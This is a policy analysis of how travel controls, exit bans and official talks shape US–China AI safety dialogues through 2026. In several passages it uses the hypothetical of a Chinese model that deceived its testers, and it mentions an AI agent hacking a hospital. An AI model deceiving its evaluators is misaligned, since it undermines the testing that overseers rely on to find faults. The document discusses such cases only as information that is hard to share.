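Some companies went further and took their employees' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, began handing in theirs in March. The year was probably 2025, because the article places this shortly after the company's R1 model, released that January, attracted worldwide attention. The companies said they took the passports because the employees' work could expose them to state or commercial secrets. According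 to the article, some firms presented this as company policy and others as government guidance, but the difference was blurred in practice.

In March 2026 the Chinese government barred Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who founded the AI agent company Manus, from leaving the country. They were living in Singapore when Meta bought Manus for $2 billion. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report based on three sources, says that China's economic planning agency summoned them to Beijing and that officials questioned them about foreign investment rules before telling them about the ban. China blocked the sale in April. Beijing routinely imposes exit bans on people it may investigate, according to Fortune (2026).

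The Manus dispute was about a sale, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat someone who had attended a dialogue. But living in Singapore did not protect the company's founders once they went to Beijing for a meeting. Most Chinese participants in a Singapore dialogue go home within a week, and the choice of venue would probably not protect them after that.

The most important change for organizers came two months later, in May, when Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel overseas. China had long applied such controls to executives of state-owned companies and researchers in sensitive fields. The 2025 advice had singled out the United States and its allies, but the approval requirement covers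 travel to any country, so moving a meeting from London to Geneva would not avoid it.

Bloomberg reported on September 28 that China had tightened the controls further, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. The spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, and officials planned to add more people to the list. An executive who comes to Geneva while their family stays in China has a strong reason to be careful there.

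Reuters could not immediately verify the May report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026), and no Chinese agency is publicly known to have confirmed it. Most articles on the controls repeat the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* or Bloomberg, so there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. Still, those three have their own reporters and describe the same trend, so organizers would be unwise to plan as if the controls did not exist.

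### What the published rules say

China's cabinet, the State Council, published two sets of rules in the summer of 2026, and neither contains the approval system that Bloomberg described.

China's new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on July 1, are mainly meant to supervise Chinese investment overseas and protect national security (Reed Smith, 2026). According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, they also restrict sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training overseas when these activities are connected with prohibited exports. Discussing a published safety policy in Geneva seems well outside that restriction, but an engineer who stayed on for a week to help a foreign laboratory repair its tests would be closer to it.

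The rules on leaving and entering China, in force since September 15, matter more to dialogue participants. Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, includes two relevant grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving:

- The person broke the law while abroad in a way that endangered national security and interests. The ban lasts from six months to three years after they return.
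- The person violated rules such as those on exporting technology, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for this ban.

If the researcher in Singapore explained how to reproduce a controlled training method, the second ground might apply. Admitting that a model had deceived its testers is harder to describe as exporting technology, but officials could invoke the first ground if they considered the result a state secret. Article 6 requires officials to give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless this could affect national security or a criminal investigation. If officials relied on that exception, the researcher might learn about the ban only at the airport, on the way to the next dialogue.

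Two lawyers, Song and Guan (2026), read the text fairly narrowly. They say that the authorities can't ban someone from leaving without a violation, so a person's job or employer alone isn't enough, and that the rules create no new general system of exit approvals. The researchers in Bloomberg's report may still need permission under older law if their jobs involve state secrets.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, is less reassured. He said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the categories "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn how China used them only from actual cases. TIMEWELL (2026), a company column on the regulation, found no detailed rules for applying the technology ban and no reported use of it by November 6. The lawyers describe what the text requires, while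 Chong predicts how officials will behave, so both could be right.

Song and Guan also distinguish an exit ban from an employer's own travel controls. Writing about public officials, they explain that an official who travels without the employer's approval has usually broken an internal rule, whereas border officers enforce a ban only after an authority has formally imposed one. The employer's approval doesn't bind that authority. If the same is true of companies, an organizer with a letter from Alibaba approving a researcher's trip can't assume that the border police will let the researcher board. A researcher whose employer has locked up their passport can't go even if the law allows it.

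The lawyers advise technology companies to keep written records of foreign trips and define in advance what employees may discuss. An organizer can help by sending a detailed agenda and a list of published readings for the company to approve and keep on file.

Under the new rules, whoever issues an invitation letter is also responsible for its accuracy, and a foreigner who lies about the reason for a visit can be barred from China for up to five years. Calling an AI safety meeting a "cultural visit" to avoid attention could therefore get the guests into more trouble than describing it accurately.

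### Participants who could not attend

There appears to be no public report of China refusing someone permission to attend an AI safety dialogue. The Decoder's article describes the closest AI cases. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, though he may just not have wanted to go. Another founder canceled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing.

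A clearer case of refusal comes from Asian studies. According to a report by the American broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public (2022), at least five scholars in China could not join an international conference in Honolulu, even by Zoom. Four people with direct knowledge said that security and education officials had intervened. The officials cited rules, published during the pandemic, that require scholars to get their university's permission for any international event, in person or online. Holding a dialogue by video therefore might not get around China's travel controls.

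The lack of reported refusals in AI is weak evidence that officials approve most travel requests. Organizers tend to invite people they think can come, and someone who can't get permission may say they are busy and has no reason to tell a journalist the truth. Organizers can make it easier for invitees to keep the reason private by never asking why they declined.

### Americans and invitations to China

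Americans can refuse to travel too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*, a scholar describes an invitation from a US–China academic venture to lead a delegation of young researchers to an international health forum, apparently in China, at the hosts' expense. The scholar approached five people. Two never replied, and the other three were enthusiastic but declined within days. The scholar then declined as well.

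The scholar doesn't say why the five lost interest, but blames a general chill in both countries. Part of the reason is practical, since only 89 nonstop flights a week connected the two countries, down from 340 before the pandemic. Researchers also worry about China's espionage law and about their reputations at home. Some American universities have tightened their rules on accepting flights, hotels or speaking fees from Chinese hosts, or banned it, because they fear losing federal research money.

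The forum was about health, and one failed delegation is weak evidence about AI dialogues. Organizers can at least fix the funding problem. A foundation can pay for the American delegation, or each side can pay its own expenses, as the nuclear weapons laboratories did in the 1990s.

A more serious reason to hesitate emerged in June 2026. Min Zin, an American citizen born in Myanmar, runs a think tank on that country and was studying for a doctorate at Berkeley. He disappeared on June 3 after going to Kunming, China, for a conference. The Chinese authorities arrested him on suspicion of spying, according to *US scholar with history of activism in Myanmar arrested in China* (Wu, 2026). An activist who knows him told Wu that he had visited China several times before, and his think tank regularly exchanged views with Chinese ones. He had also been invited to China, according to the headline of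 Hindustan Times' *A U.S. scholar was invited to China. Then he vanished* (2026).

The US government says China is holding him improperly. Chinese officials rejected this in August and said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law, AFP reported. DVB, a Burmese news organization, reported on December 5 that he had been moved to a criminal detention center, citing the State Department and his wife.

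Min Zin's work was politically sensitive in ways that most AI safety research is not. He had been an activist in Myanmar's 1988 uprising, and his think tank had published on rare-earth exports to China. Outsiders also can't assess the accusation without seeing the evidence. But he seems to have had an invitation, a Chinese partner and several uneventful earlier trips, all of which might previously have reassured an American deciding whether to visit Beijing.

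### The digital-economy dialogue in Beijing

A large advantage of meeting in China is that Chinese participants don't need a passport or permission to leave the country. A local partner with good official connections can also find out beforehand whether the authorities object.

The National Committee on US–China Relations, an American nonprofit, used such a partner for the text about visas. It held the eighth round of its digital economy dialogue with the China-US Green Fund in Beijing on October 28–31, 2025. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman and a former official at China's economic planning agency, led the Chinese delegation. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation.

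The discussions were off the record, but the organizers published the delegates' names and affiliations with the agreed text. This makes it hard to call such a meeting secret, though outsiders still don't know who argued for what. The text includes some awkward admissions, but attributes them only to each delegation as a whole. For example, the Americans recognized that China's controls on rare earths hurt the American chip and defense industries, and the Chinese acknowledged that these controls could reduce China's market share. A critic in Congress could learn the names of the eight American delegates, but not which of them made a particular statement.

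The delegates made six recommendations on AI. They wanted the two countries to:

- agree on norms for advanced AI, such as not launching cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure
- support global AI summits and work on safety "red lines", and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks
- start official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on making their tests compatible
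- consider joint research in less sensitive fields, such as healthcare, biotechnology and green technology
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts
- discuss training data, including copyright and synthetic data

The delegates thought the two countries could make their testing methods compatible without adopting the same standards. A Chinese laboratory could then understand how an American one had tested a model for hacking ability, even if the two governments disagreed about how much ability was too much. The delegates also noted that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so official talks on "AI safety" might start with each side expecting a different subject.

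The choice of biotechnology as a less sensitive field is harder to understand, because in the same text the delegates list biological risks among the main American concerns about AI security. A joint project on diagnosing cancer might well be harmless, but one on designing proteins could need as much caution as anything else on the list.

The delegates also wanted future talks to include AI companies, and suggested a separate AI dialogue on commercial uses and safety practices. None of the eight Americans worked for a leading AI developer. The closest was probably Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies. The Chinese delegates were mostly professors and people from industry associations and research institutes. They could speak knowledgeably about policy and chip supply, but probably not about how a new model had behaved in unpublished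 tests.

### Who can come, and what they can say

The choice of venue helps determine who attends. The table combines published rules with the anonymous reports about Chinese laboratories, so it shows what an organizer should expect, which is not always what the law requires.

| Venue | University scholars | Retired officials | Laboratory staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third country | Chinese scholars often need their university's permission; Americans can usually go | Chinese may need approval; Americans with security clearances must report the trip | Leading Chinese researchers reportedly need official approval and may not have their passports; Americans need their employer's consent |
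| China, with an approved partner | Easy for Chinese; Americans have to consider detention and rules on Chinese funding | Fairly easy for Chinese; riskier for Americans who know secrets | Chinese need no exit permission, but still need their employer's consent; American companies may not want to send anyone |
| United States | Chinese may have trouble with visas or at the border | Chinese may also find the visit politically awkward | Officials have reportedly advised leading Chinese researchers to stay away since 2025 |

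A meeting in Singapore is therefore likely to attract Chinese professors and retired officials, while Western companies can still send their own researchers. The Geneva talks of 2023 had much the same imbalance before these controls existed. If an American asks in Singapore whether a Chinese company's newest model deceived its testers, a professor may frankly reply that they don't know, which wouldn't help anybody find the fault.

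The researcher who knows the answer could attend more easily in Beijing. But colleagues from the same company may also be there, the host may have to report to officials, and the researcher has no more legal right to answer there than abroad. The American who asks the question also runs a greater risk in Beijing than in Singapore.

The need for official approval affects how candidly participants speak. Like the Soviet scientists at Pugwash, approved participants have to consider whether they will be allowed to make the next trip, but they are also more likely to be listened to at home. Those whom officials trust most may feel safer departing from a prepared position. Organizers therefore shouldn't treat approved participants as mere spokesmen or assume that their views are typical of Chinese researchers.

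Organizers can get around part of the problem by holding a preparatory meeting in China. Laboratory staff could explain which published results they consider important and which questions they would like to ask foreign colleagues, and a professor could take these to Singapore. This is slow, and the professor can't answer detailed follow-up questions. Passing on unpublished results this way would also be dangerous, because the professor could be accused of leaking them.

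The Beijing delegates wanted leading laboratories to discuss loss of control in a forum "not subject to bilateral pressures". If Bloomberg's reports are right, China's top laboratory researchers would need their government's approval to join such a forum abroad.

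## Official US–China AI talks in 2024 and 2026

Government officials attend official talks as part of their job, so they don't face the travel approvals that can keep a laboratory researcher at home. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks, and they later added a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, one of the hardest subjects for private participants to discuss safely.

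### What official approval changes

Most of the laws that worry private participants punish people who act without permission. China's Counter-Espionage Law covers those who provide information "illegally", which is unlikely to cover a diplomat following instructions. China's State Secrets Law lets institutions give state secrets to foreign recipients if they follow the national rules. In the US, the Logan Act applies only to Americans who act without their government's authority, and the Commerce Department can license the release of controlled technology. Members of an official delegation also usually have some immunity from arrest in the country they visit.

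In return, officials mostly keep to positions that their governments have cleared. Before a meeting, the relevant ministries agree on what the delegation may say, and each can strike out lines. Suppose an American official asks a Chinese counterpart whether a Chinese company's unreleased model has deceived its testers. The counterpart will probably repeat the public position that China takes human control of AI very seriously. But the counterpart can also take the question back to Beijing and return months later with an approved answer, which the researcher at the Beijing workshop had no practical way to do.

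Officials who join unofficial talks in a private capacity (Track 1.5) have less protection. They can try out an idea their ministry hasn't approved, and the ministry can disown it if it goes badly, but they have no permission to disclose anything. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that, as part of one such series, people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere in Beijing in August 2026 to discuss cooperation on AI, as well as trade and political trust.

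MLex, summarizing a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes the officials as representatives of their agencies, although the "Track 1.5" label implies that they spoke for themselves. The coverage on state television also makes it harder to see their attendance as private. An American who heard one of them suggest a common testing standard would have had to guess whether it was a personal idea or an official message.

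### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

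The two governments had planned to compare views on AI's risks and how to manage them. American officials told reporters beforehand that they would not discuss joint research or negotiate over US controls on technology exports.

The two governments issued separate readouts and no joint statement. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The American officials said they raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese officials said they objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and they wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules. The delegations announced no joint project and no plan for new rules.

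Ryan Hass of Brookings later called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed the two governments for not aligning their expectations. Hass helps run an unofficial dialogue that could help with such preparation, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the choice of delegates supports it. Geopolitechs notes that China put its America specialists in charge and gave supporting roles to the science ministry, the internet regulator and other agencies that know more about AI. Chinese officials seem to have treated the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, while the American delegates worked on technology and national security and wanted to discuss specific risks.

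Geopolitechs views the result more favorably, as a meaningful step that the two sides could discuss AI safety calmly at all. That is fair for a first meeting, but the governments agreed later in 2024 to hold a second round, and Biden's term apparently ended without one. The year's more definite result came at a summit in November, where the two presidents endorsed human control over nuclear weapons decisions.

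### The agreements of May and September 2026

Trump's officials showed little interest in reviving the talks until the spring of 2026, when American models became much better at finding security flaws in software. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) gives no date, list of delegates or agenda for it.

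The White House had not formally announced the agreement by then, but Trump and Bessent had discussed it on television. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. A delegate limited to a cleared position could not have been so frank about the president's doubts. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. Three months earlier in Munich, the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed misuse by non-state actors, according to Tsinghua CISS, but this doesn't show that Bessent got the idea from them.

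Officials discussed AI again on September 20 in New York, where Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had come for trade talks with Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

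Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments published their accounts of the visit on September 26. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both governments said they would have a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". Both called it the "next" exchange even though the dialogue was new, probably because they counted the conversation in New York as the first.

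The Chinese government called the subject of the talks AI, while the White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, which Trump prefers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use that name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and its later reports all use "AI", so if Xi did agree, Chinese officials have not followed through.

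Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. If a Chinese AI agent of ordinary ability broke into an American hospital's computers, the White House would presumably count this as an "SI incident", since it uses the term for all AI. A Chinese official who took the English name literally could conclude that the channel was only for far more capable systems. If someone raises the issue, the people who run the channel can easily settle it in advance, as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams tried to do with their glossary.

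Berkowitz also points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Those details matter because a warning can reveal a capability. A Chinese official who reported the hospital attack would be admitting that a Chinese system could carry out such an attack and that its developer had lost control of it. If the governments had already agreed to report any attack on a hospital within a day, the official would only be following a rule. Without such a rule, the safest course for the official is to wait for instructions, and the warning might come too late to prevent the damage.

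Earlier channels have a discouraging record. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing declined. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither this agreement nor the one on AI safety guarantees that either side will answer a call.

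### Shenzhen, and whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In the official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. Trump told NBC that the leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

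Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

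Many warships carry guns that can automatically shoot down an incoming missile, because a sailor may not react in time. Bessent's first version would seem to forbid using them automatically, while the second would allow it. The Chinese readout includes Xi's general appeal for human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions, so outsiders have only Bessent's word that there was one.

It is unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place in November, as both governments had promised. Officials said little about it beforehand. On October 8, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests that the foreign ministry, which led the talks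 in 2024, was no longer in charge. On September 24, the day before Xi's visit to Washington ended, the commerce ministry had told reporters about the AI discussion in New York.

On November 10 Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He may have meant that the presidents' conversation would count as the promised exchange, or that officials would meet alongside them. Neither Xinhua's readout nor the Reuters report on his CNBC interview mentions a separate round. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because accounts of summits often leave out meetings between lower-ranking officials. If one did, it is also unclear who attended and whether anyone disclosed anything about a model.

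An unofficial organizer who held a promised meeting this quietly would risk headlines like those that followed the 2023 Geneva talks. Secrecy carries less personal risk for government delegates, because nobody can accuse a Treasury official of conducting foreign policy without permission. But engineers and policy experts outside government can't build on talks they don't know about.

### Could officials exchange what private participants can't?

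In his November 10 speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York, Bessent announced that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to exchange practices for keeping humans in command of the technology.

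"Best practices" could cover very different kinds of information. Officials could authorize some exchanges by themselves but would need a company's help with others.

| What the two sides might exchange | Who has it | What official approval would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How testing is organized, such as who can delay a release | Governments and companies; much of it is public | Nearly everything |
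| Techniques for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities | Specialist testers, many of them at companies | The secrecy and export questions, but not the company's ownership of the technique |
| Results for an unreleased model | Mostly the company that built it | Whether the government objects, but not whether the company consents |

Officials are most likely to exchange information about how testing is organized. An American official could explain when during development a company lets government testers see a model, and a Chinese official could explain what a company must submit before it opens a chatbot to the public. Each country might learn something useful about the other's procedures, but private experts can already discuss most of this using published documents.

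Official talks could add more by covering testing techniques. Guest and Williams advised unofficial participants to avoid methods for bringing out a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks. Two governments could decide that sharing one narrow method was worth the risk, and limit the exchange to a few named people. A private organizer has no authority to make that decision. But official approval doesn't make the method less dangerous, so a cautious government might also choose to avoid it.

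The question about the deceptive model is in the last row of the table. If Beijing approved and the company consented, a Chinese delegation could report that a certain kind of training had led a model to deceive its testers, and American laboratories could look for the same fault. This would be an advantage over every unofficial meeting so far. But the company would have to tell its government about an embarrassing fault and let officials pass the information to a rival country.

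American officials have a similar problem. Bessent said in May that everything the leading American companies had done with the government on AI was voluntary, so a company that feared its test results would reach Beijing could share less with the government. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets learned on the job, unless another law authorizes it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI put a comparable duty on the officials who assess those services. A diplomat with an approved position on testing therefore isn't automatically free to share what the government's testers know.

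### Scientists and company staff

In its account of the speech, Reuters doesn't say who would take part in the exchange or whether the governments' approval would cover anyone outside government. The officials named in reports of the 2026 talks mostly work on trade and finance. They would need technical advisers to discuss testing in any depth, and many of the best-qualified people work for companies.

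Suppose the Chinese government added the researcher from the workshop to its delegation. Answering an approved question in the meeting room would be much safer for the researcher than answering it at a private workshop. But if an American asked an uncleared follow-up question at dinner, the researcher would face nearly the same risk as at the workshop, except that colleagues from the ministry would be at the table. The researcher and any American engineer on the other delegation would still need their employers' permission, and the engineer might also need an export license.

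Approved topics partly solved this problem in the 1990s laboratory exchange, but those scientists worked for institutions that their governments controlled. For AI, the governments would have to specify in writing who could disclose which results, and get the companies to sign too. Neither government has published anything like that.

Company executives sometimes attend summits. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, attended those in Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to Reuters' report on the speech. But an invitation to travel with a president does not authorize anyone to discuss a model's faults, and Huang would have been an unusual choice to explain safety tests because Nvidia makes chips.

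The official talks mainly give unofficial participants political cover. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Guo said that China would keep up exchanges with the United States through the official dialogue "and other channels". He may not have meant academic exchanges, but a Chinese professor who needs a university's permission to travel to Singapore could quote him in the application. An American could cite the Treasury secretary's wish for the two countries to compare testing practices. Neither statement would protect a participant who revealed an unpublished result.

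### Do talks encourage concessions?

Some American critics worry that officials might delay sanctions, soften rules on chip exports or avoid criticizing China publicly because they fear that Beijing will cancel the next round of talks. In 2023 Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who then chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the Biden administration's approach "zombie engagement". The State Department had reportedly held back export controls and sanctions that year to limit the damage to relations after the balloon incident. Gallagher was criticizing talks with China in general, but the argument also applies to AI talks, because Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about chip controls.

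This worry is more reasonable in the 2026 talks because Bessent and He negotiate about tariffs and farm purchases as well as AI, so either could offer a concession in one area for progress in another. American export controls have been part of such a bargain before. Under the November 2025 trade truce, Washington suspended for one year a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, while Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths.

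Supporters can reply that the United States has kept talking to China about AI without making concessions on chips. The American delegation in Geneva refused to negotiate over export controls, and the Chinese delegation still attended. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. The timing of the new restrictions suggests that the administration was not afraid of upsetting the dialogue.

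Singer accepts that skepticism about official AI talks is appropriate but thinks the technology has changed the case for them. American models have found security flaws that experts missed for decades, and Chinese models will probably soon be able to do the same. Criminals could then use a model from either country against American banks. If that is right, the United States has a security interest in Chinese developers testing their models carefully. China has much the same interest in American models, so Beijing is not doing Washington a favor by discussing how to test them.

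This is a good reason to talk, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. Two governments can both benefit from a dialogue that one of them wants more, perhaps because its leader would like something to announce. Bessent presented the agreement on military AI as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. A president who needs an achievement at the next summit will find it harder to walk out.

Keeping export controls off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander advise, would reduce the danger, and officials could go further by moving the AI talks out of the trade negotiations. But the talks would then lose the direct access that Bessent and He have to their presidents, and a separate group of technical officials might find, as the delegations did in Geneva, that they had little authority to agree on anything.

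The critics also tend to focus on chips, but an exchange about testing could involve a concession too. An American official eager for a success might share a technique that helps Chinese developers bring out dangerous abilities in their models. A Chinese official could make the same mistake and would have to explain it to the secrecy authorities.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when they may also settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. If they also announce something on AI there, outsiders will find it very hard to tell whether either side made trade concessions to get it.
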